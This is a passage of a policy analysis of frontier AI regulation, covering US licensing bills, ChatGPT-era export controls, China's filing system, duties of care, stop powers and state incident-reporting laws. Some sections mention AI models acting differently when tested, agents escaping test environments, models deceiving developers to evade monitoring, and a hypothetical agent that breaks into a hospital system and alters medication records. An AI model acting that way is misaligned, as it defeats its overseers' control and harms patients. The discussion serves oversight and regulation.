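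In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a short framework for legislation. According to the outline from Blumenthal's office, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants. The framework didn't specify exactly which models needed a licence, and the Center for AI Policy asked the senators to do so in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*.

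By 2025, support for licensing had weakened. In May, Altman told the Senate that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September, would not require a licence, but developers of models above 10^26 FLOP would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

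The bill sets no pass mark. A model could do badly on every test, and the developer could still release it as long as it had cooperated. The senators evidently wanted evidence first. The department would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements, and would update the plan every year. It would also propose options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. (The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.)

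According to the law firm King & Spalding, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government compulsory access to frontier models, but would not require approval before release or force developers to fix problems found in testing.

### ControlAI's regulator and the 2026 permit bill

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, wants something much closer to full licensing. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

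- A training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP. The applicant would file a plan for reducing risks, including how it would shut down a system that became too dangerous.
- A compute licence for cloud companies and data centres with a capacity above 10^17 FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.
- An application licence for firms building on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the firm did not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

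The software firm that fine-tuned a model for care homes would therefore need a licence, though it should get one automatically. ControlAI's American version would also make such firms declare the purpose and sector of each application.

The compute threshold is surprisingly low. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so around 100 of them would reach it. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take more than three years to train a model at ControlAI's own training threshold:

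10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

Many university computing centres would need a licence. The Romney bill required data centres to report themselves only at 10^20 operations per second, a threshold a thousand times higher.

ControlAI would also ban developers from building superintelligence, systems that escape their designated environment or systems that improve other AI systems, even if these fall below the thresholds. Taken literally, the last ban would outlaw distillation. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

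Congress has had a licensing bill before it since September 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed it. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

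The Ban Superintelligence Act would in effect set up a permit system for AI short of superintelligence. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would need a new department's permission to work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would define "advanced", could change the definition as the technology progressed, and would have complete access to companies' data centres and computer systems. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years.

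Letting the secretary define "advanced" avoids the problem of a fixed threshold, but a company couldn't tell from the statute whether it needed a permit. Wilkins reports growing support for the bill as Democrats prepare to take control of Congress, but doubts remain about whether the party's moderates will back it.

| Proposal | What it controls | Who decides | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
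| Blumenthal and Hawley framework, 2023 | Companies with sophisticated or high-risk models | Independent oversight body | Working programmes for risk, testing, data and incidents |
| Romney bill, 2024 | Release, through a veto | Department of Commerce | Sufficient safeguards against five kinds of risk |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Release, through compulsory testing | Department of Energy runs the tests | Participation only |
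| ControlAI's UK plan | Training, large data centres and applications | AISI as a regulator | A plan for reducing risks, and no banned capabilities |
| Ban Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Work on "advanced" AI | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Compliance with the department's directives |

### Approval without a licensing law

Some critics say the United States already has a de facto licensing system. CSIS reports that in spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, spoke of a process in which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Under the order that Trump signed on 2 June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing.

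Export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models followed ten days later and led to the models' removal from public access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this changed what "voluntary" meant. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release.

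The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, can't show what OpenAI would have done without the Anthropic case. But the sequence of events supports its main point, that a company can feel unable to release a model without official consent even when no law requires it. The system also lacks the public standard and clear route of appeal that make a licence tolerable. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to write the rules and courts to review the decisions.

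### China's filing system

China has the closest working example of approval before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A company offering the public a service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the filing works as an approval, because companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they release the service.

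A Chinese technical standard from 2024 set numerical pass marks for the assessment. The company had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. A similar national standard replaced this one in November 2025.

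By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services. Local offices had registered another 105 applications built on models already on file. This lighter procedure resembles ControlAI's application licence.

Unlike the Western proposals, China's measures apply to services offered to the public, whatever the training compute. They exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese company doesn't need this approval to train a model or to use one privately. Their purpose also differs, since much of the system is political censorship, and the list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values".

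Still, China has shown that an authority can put hundreds of AI services through a test with a numerical pass mark. Such testing is easier because a reviewer can recognise a forbidden answer by reading it. A 90% pass mark would be useless for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because one good answer could be enough.

### What a testable safety standard needs

People most often compare the licensing of frontier AI to drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a stated use in a stated group of patients. The manufacturer must wait 30 days after applying before it can start testing a new drug in people. It then runs controlled trials, usually assigning patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, and measures an outcome chosen beforehand. The FDA assesses whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks for the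 stated use. Medical devices have their own approval rules.

The drug standard is testable because the question is narrow. The drug in the trial is the same as the one in the pharmacy, and patients respond to it in broadly similar ways. Even so, a trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

Nuclear regulators can't run trials of disasters, so they rely on calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers estimate the risk by following chains of failures. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, all its backup generators fail on one such occasion in 1,000, and staff then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten:

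0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 × 10^-6 per year, or once in 200,000 years

They add up the chains they can identify and compare the total with the benchmark. The method works because engineers have long records of how often pumps and generators fail. It can give badly wrong results when one event causes several failures at once, as the earthquake and tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011.

There are many tests for frontier AI models but no agreed standard for passing them. The standard in the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would be hard to apply. It defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. This resembles the FDA's test for drugs, but a drug has a stated use and measured effects. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe.

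More testing doesn't easily solve this. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 randomly chosen requests, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million such requests a day, that would still allow up to 300 dangerous answers. The calculation also holds only if test requests resemble real ones, but attackers keep rewording a request until something works, and a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

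The Romney bill's baseline suggests a better experiment. Researchers could give one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a harmless task that requires similar skills to weapons work. Much like a drug trial, this would measure how much the model adds, which is what matters. The bill left the new office to decide how much extra help is too much. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities were at an early stage and needed to become more standardised, more objective and better at predicting real danger.

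Opponents of licensing can fairly say that an authority without a standard for safety would be making political decisions and presenting them as technical ones. Supporters can reply that if nobody can show that a model is safe, a company that releases it is also relying on its own guess. The two sides disagree about who should bear the consequences of this uncertainty.

Some licence conditions don't depend on predicting a model's behaviour. An inspector can check whether a company protects its model weights, logs what its agents do and can switch them off. That makes a company licence more practical today than a release licence meant to certify safety.

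### Knowledge, incumbents and delay

A licensing authority would know less about each model than its developer. Licensing helps a little, because the applicant has to supply the evidence and the authority can refuse an incomplete application. The authority still needs staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. The Romney bill authorised $50 million for its office and let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, with others on loan from agencies such as the Department of Energy. That might be enough to review a few models a year, but not to repeat the developers' work.

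A shortage of expertise also makes regulatory capture more likely. Capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, often because it depends on them for information and its staff hope to work for them later. Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring officials to wait before moving to industry, rotating staff between roles and drawing on independent experts. The Blumenthal and Hawley framework included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the same reason.

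Under ControlAI's American plan, the regulator would fund itself through fees from the companies, as the FDA does. That seems riskier for frontier AI, because the FDA collects fees from a large industry, while a frontier AI regulator might depend on five or six companies for its budget.

Licences could also protect incumbents by keeping new competitors out. How serious this is depends mostly on the threshold. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A 10^26 FLOP training run would then cost about $140 million, so the cost of applying for a licence would make little difference to whether a newcomer could compete. At ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the run would cost about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, and a long application could be a real obstacle for them. Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies for smaller companies.

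A licensing system can protect incumbents whatever its first supporters intended. When the head of a leading AI company asks for licences, as Altman did, it is natural to suspect that he wants to shut out rivals. His later change of position counts somewhat against the simplest version of that theory, since OpenAI was still a leading company in 2025 and would still have benefited from licensing.

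Licensing could also allow political favouritism. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Published criteria and access to the courts would reduce that risk, but companies will always have reason to lobby an official who has discretion over a valuable product.

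At the pace Epoch AI found for reasoning models, a 90-day review would keep roughly three and a half points of progress on its capabilities index from the public at any time, about half the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3. If every release waited 90 days, the public would always be a few months behind, but progress need not slow down. The delay would hurt most when a new model could help defenders, such as a hospital looking for security holes in its network before an attacker finds them. It would also be intolerable if every small update needed a new review, so any workable scheme needs something like ControlAI's automatic approvals.

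OpenAI waited 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited preview and its reported approval, much less than the Romney bill's 90-day limit. But the process was informal, so OpenAI had no legal deadline and would have had no formal refusal to appeal if approval had been denied.

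## Duties of care and powers to block a model

A law can let companies train and release models without permission but give them a duty of care, which makes them responsible for preventing harm. It can also give an authority a stop power, which lets it block, restrict or withdraw a particular model that looks dangerous. Most models would never be subject to an order, so this approach delays companies much less than licensing does. But the authority has to notice the danger in time, and often has to prove it.

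### What a duty of care requires

A duty of care obliges a company to take the precautions that a reasonable company would take in its position. American judges sometimes express this as a comparison, following a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose extra testing costs $500,000 and would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster. The expected saving is $1 million, so a reasonable company would run the tests. But nobody can estimate that probability with much confidence for a frontier model. A court would probably rely on what other developers do, which is a poor guide if they are all careless. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two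 years.

The comparison can also raise standards, because once one leading company takes a precaution, a court can ask why another didn't. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

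The harder choice is whether to enforce the duty before anyone gets hurt. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, prompted the first major dispute over this. Anthropic's suggested amendments, quoted in the LessWrong forum discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, asked legislators to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused rather than deciding in advance which precautions they should take. Anthropic argued that the catastrophes were still hypothetical and the industry was still working out best practice.

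Liability deters a company less when the harm it could cause exceeds what it is worth. A firm worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so it has too little financial reason to be careful. Anthropic's position has since moved, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants regulation as well as liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI legislation should not shield them from such claims. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democratic draft from October 2026 that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

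### The Senate draft

The bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design those models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

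According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators also debated letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The developer would have to show that it was careful, possibly before anyone was injured, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the injured person has to prove that the company was careless.

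The reported terms omit many of the details that would determine how strong the power was, such as how dangerous a model must be and how quickly an order would take effect. Stan notes that the senators had not settled how much power the government would hold and were divided over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. By 29 September the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

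### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's conditions for blocking a model's release or use. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that gave thousands of hospitals wrong drug doses would not meet this last condition, however many patients died.

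The process for suspending a model could start with an independent evaluator, which the developer may pay as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then petition a federal judge. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), only the federal district court in Washington, DC could order the suspension, and the draft bars every other department, agency and official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

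The department would have a heavy burden of proof. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

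Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would hear about that harm anyway, because the department's petition would be entirely about it, but the draft requires the judge to weigh only the considerations against blocking the model. The burden of proof is a more serious problem, because an evaluator chosen by the company may be the government's only source of information from inside it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

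Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set a standard for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law. However, Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

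Export controls cut off access to two of Anthropic's models on June 12, 2026, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The episode gave Anthropic reason to want a judge involved. LawAI, a legal research group, calls the legal authorities behind such interventions potentially questionable and wants Congress to remedy the lack of due process for affected companies.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft on similar grounds, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. Cimino compared the proposed procedure to the urgent court orders available for workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. Because a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, Mowshowitz wants the government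 to take the model down first and argue afterwards, with a quick route to court.

Anthropic's own policy paper from four months earlier contains something close to this. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers a menu of powers. An agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
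- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. For the first three violations, the agency need only prove that nobody has checked the model properly, which is much easier than proving that it is dangerous. The paper would let lawmakers require the agency to go to court for every remedy, but for imminent risks it also suggests provisional orders that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

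Cimino committed most firmly to revising the draft on preemption. Cimino accepted that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used" but offered only to discuss it further. Cimino also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, which came from California law.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised draft. Instead, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the frontier. They don't include a stop power, although a speed limit would need some way of stopping a company that broke it.

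The American designs differ most in who has to go to court:

| Design | Who decides | Who must prove what | When a block takes effect | How the developer contests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, September 2026 | The government | Developer shows reasonable steps on request; standard for a block unsettled | Unsettled | Sues in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | A federal judge | Commerce Department proves imminent catastrophic risk | When the judge orders it | Opposes the petition in court |
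| Anthropic's June framework, with provisional orders | An agency, then a court | Agency shows one of four violations | Before the court rules, if the risk is imminent | Expedited court review |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | The administration | No published standard for judging models | Access ended on 12 June | No clear route |

### European and British powers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act by restricting or withdrawing a general-purpose model. The Act covers more kinds of risk than Anthropic's draft.

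The UK has no equivalent, but some members of the House of Lords want one. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give the government emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres that threatened national security. He called this a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure.

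A power over British data centres would do little to block a model running on servers in Virginia. Britain's dependence on foreign technology also exposes it to other governments' powers to block models. British users lost access to Mythos and Fable in June, when the US government barred people who were not US citizens from using them.

### A dangerous test result, and no harm yet

Suppose a developer plans to release a hosted model in ten days. An outside evaluator runs a controlled experiment like the one suggested for licensing, and volunteers who use the model get much further than those who don't on a harmless task that resembles growing a dangerous virus. The safeguards don't prevent this, but the model has not yet caused any harm.

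If the law relied on deterrence alone, nobody could stop a developer from releasing a model that a test had shown to be dangerous. The test could later help victims prove that the developer knew about the danger. A law with pre-harm enforcement, which Anthropic opposed in SB 1047, would let the state act on the developer's precautions before anyone was harmed.

Under the Senate draft, the commerce secretary could ask the developer to show that it had taken reasonable steps. The senators had not settled the standard that this evidence would have to meet. If the government judged the model unsafe, it could block the release, and the company would have to sue to challenge the decision.

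Anthropic's draft would give the evaluator up to 72 hours to report the result if it considered the risk imminent. The Commerce Department would then have about a week to build a case and persuade a judge. The experiment shows that the model helps people with a relevant task, but not that anyone intends to make a weapon or would succeed. A careful judge could accept that the model was dangerous and still find that more than 50 deaths were not imminent. The developer could go ahead unless the judge issued an order by the tenth day.

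The June framework fits this case much better. The evaluator's finding that a significant risk remained despite the safeguards would itself be a violation, and the agency could seek to stop the deployment without showing that an attack was imminent.

In the EU, the model would almost certainly count as posing systemic risk, and the Commission could use its power to restrict it there. The British proposal seems less suited to this case because it is meant for emergencies, and ministers would have nothing to switch off in the UK if the model was unreleased and ran on foreign servers.

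### When the weights are public

All of this assumes a hosted model, which one company can turn off. Now suppose the developer publishes the weights. The 400-billion-parameter model from the scope example takes up about 800 gigabytes if each parameter occupies two bytes. A connection running at one gigabit per second can download that in under two hours:

800 × 8 ÷ 1 = 6,400 seconds, or about 1 hour 47 minutes

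Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator has 72 hours to report. In that time, someone could download about 40 copies over that one connection, and the developer could not recall any of them.

With a block, the authority could still make the developer take down its download page, and could perhaps order cloud companies within its jurisdiction to stop offering the model. Hospitals and other law-abiding users would comply, but somebody planning an attack would keep their copy, so the order would mainly restrict people who are unlikely to misuse the model.

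Many open-weight developers would also fall outside these schemes. The June framework covers only companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall below the compute threshold.

A block on an open-weight model is effective only if it comes before publication. At that point, the only evidence comes from tests, and the harm is hardest to describe as imminent.

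## Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents

An authority can block a dangerous model only if it knows about the danger, and the developer nearly always knows first. The three US state laws therefore mainly require developers to disclose what they know. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report with each release, submit summaries of internal deployment risks to the state, and report serious incidents. California and Illinois also protect some of the employees who raise concerns.

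California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same effective date for Illinois's act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July. New York and Illinois both copied much of California's wording.

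The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create similar duties nationally. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as part of a broader framework called the Great American AI Act. The EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties.

### Registration and safety frameworks

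From January 2027, New York and Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the state's costs. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The requirement somewhat resembles a licence, except that the text gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete statement. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for not filing.

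The safety framework is more important. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. The developer must explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the internal governance that ensures these processes are carried out. The framework must address the risks of internal use, including a model evading the developer's oversight, and state how it draws on recognised standards and when the developer will update it.

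A large developer must publish this framework on its website and follow it. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Companies had voluntarily published similar frameworks for years, but no regulator could fine a company for violating its own.

However, the law sets no minimum for what a framework promises. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". If a framework commits the company to testing whether every new model could help someone make biological weapons, the attorney general can check that the tests took place, but a commitment to "considering appropriate tests" leaves almost nothing to check. New York's wording is slightly stronger because it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's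 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each one.

Companies must review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could apparently weaken its framework, release a model under the new terms and publish the change four weeks later.

Illinois requires a framework only from January 2028. Its ten subjects match California's, so companies that comply in California should have little to add.

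Companies that sign the EU Code give their full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. European officials therefore see more than Californian ones, but the public may see less.

### The report at release

When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report at the same time or earlier. Every frontier developer has to include the basics:

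- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Only large developers must also report on danger, by summarizing their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare.

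The developer has a lot of control over this report. It has to publish only summaries of its assessments, so the underlying test results can stay private. It also explains in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. That decision matters because companies often improve a model through a series of updates, each of which may look minor on its own.

All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the full version for five years. California's law doesn't require developers to send that version to anyone, so the attorney general would probably have to open an investigation to see it.

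Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their framework. A false or misleading statement doesn't break these rules if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

### Models that only the developer uses

The release report does not cover models that a company uses only internally. For these models, large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois.

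A Californian developer can set a different reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, whereas New York's office must agree to any change. Both states keep these summaries confidential and exempt them from public records requests.

This is the only routine report to the government that covers unreleased models, and the cases of agents breaking out of test environments suggest it is worth having. But it covers the developer's assessments, not what its models did. A company that assessed the risk of a break-in as low in March and had a break-in in April would not have to mention the break-in in this report until it wrote another assessment. The company would have to report the break-in separately if it met the legal definition of an incident.

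### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" as one of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
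- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is reportable | The four events above | Same | Same | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
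| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
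| Who receives the report | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The injury requirement excludes some serious events. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first heading until someone was injured, which could be months after the service began using the model.

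The FRONTIER Act would remove this requirement. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, makes unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control each reportable on their own. The office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and enforce the penalties. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 notes that this version would also displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

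The three state acts require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their fines apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could miss the reporting deadline without facing a civil penalty under any of them.

The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. In California and New York, it also gives whether the event involved internal use. Developers may add to the report later but don't have to. New York's office can ask for more by rule, including information after an incident, and this may prove to be one of the RAISE Act's more useful provisions.

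Federal law could eventually replace some of this paperwork. California can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least as strict. New York has a similar provision but would still require a copy of each report.

### A break-in during a test

Suppose a large developer that operates in all three states is testing an unreleased agent. On 20 January 2027 the agent reaches the internet and uses a stolen password to enter a hospital's computer system. Nobody at the company notices until 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, when an engineer finds the episode in the logs.

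In the first version, the agent only reads some files. The developer then probably owes no incident report to any of the three states, because nobody took the weights, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It might owe one if the agent had hidden its activity from the company's monitors, but the developer alone would decide whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

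The EU Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if no one is injured. A report would be due to the AI Office by Saturday 6 March if the breach was serious enough and if EU rules covered the model, which is doubtful before release.

In the second version, the agent also changes some medication records, and a patient is injured by a wrong dose. This looks like a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The deadlines would be:

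- **Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m.:** If the altered records still pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.
- **Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.:** Reports are due to New York's office and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
- **Tuesday 16 March:** A report is due to Cal OES.

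The developer might still contest the duty, because the state laws don't define loss of control. It could argue that an agent that used forbidden means to do its assigned task was misbehaving but still under control. That argument seems weak once a patient has been hurt, though a court would have to settle it.

None of the three acts requires the developer to tell the hospital, although the hospital most needs to know because it has to find and correct the altered records. An authority that received the 24-hour notice would presumably pass it on, and data protection law might require a notice if the agent accessed patients' personal data.

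The 40 days before the engineer looked at the logs also don't count toward the deadlines. A company that rarely checks what its agents are doing can discover an incident very late and still report it on time. New York and Illinois prevent a different kind of delay. Their deadlines run from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion.

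OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach between 10 and 40 days after learning of it. On the known facts, neither a 72-hour deadline nor California's would have applied, because nobody was injured. If they had applied, OpenAI would have missed the 72-hour deadline and might have met California's.

A similar case influenced the debate in Congress. In Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Erin Houchin describes an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week in July, and calls the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under California's law, it could well have stayed private, because the company would have had to report it only if someone was hurt or the system had deceived its developer, and Cal OES would have kept any report confidential.

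### Protection for whistleblowers

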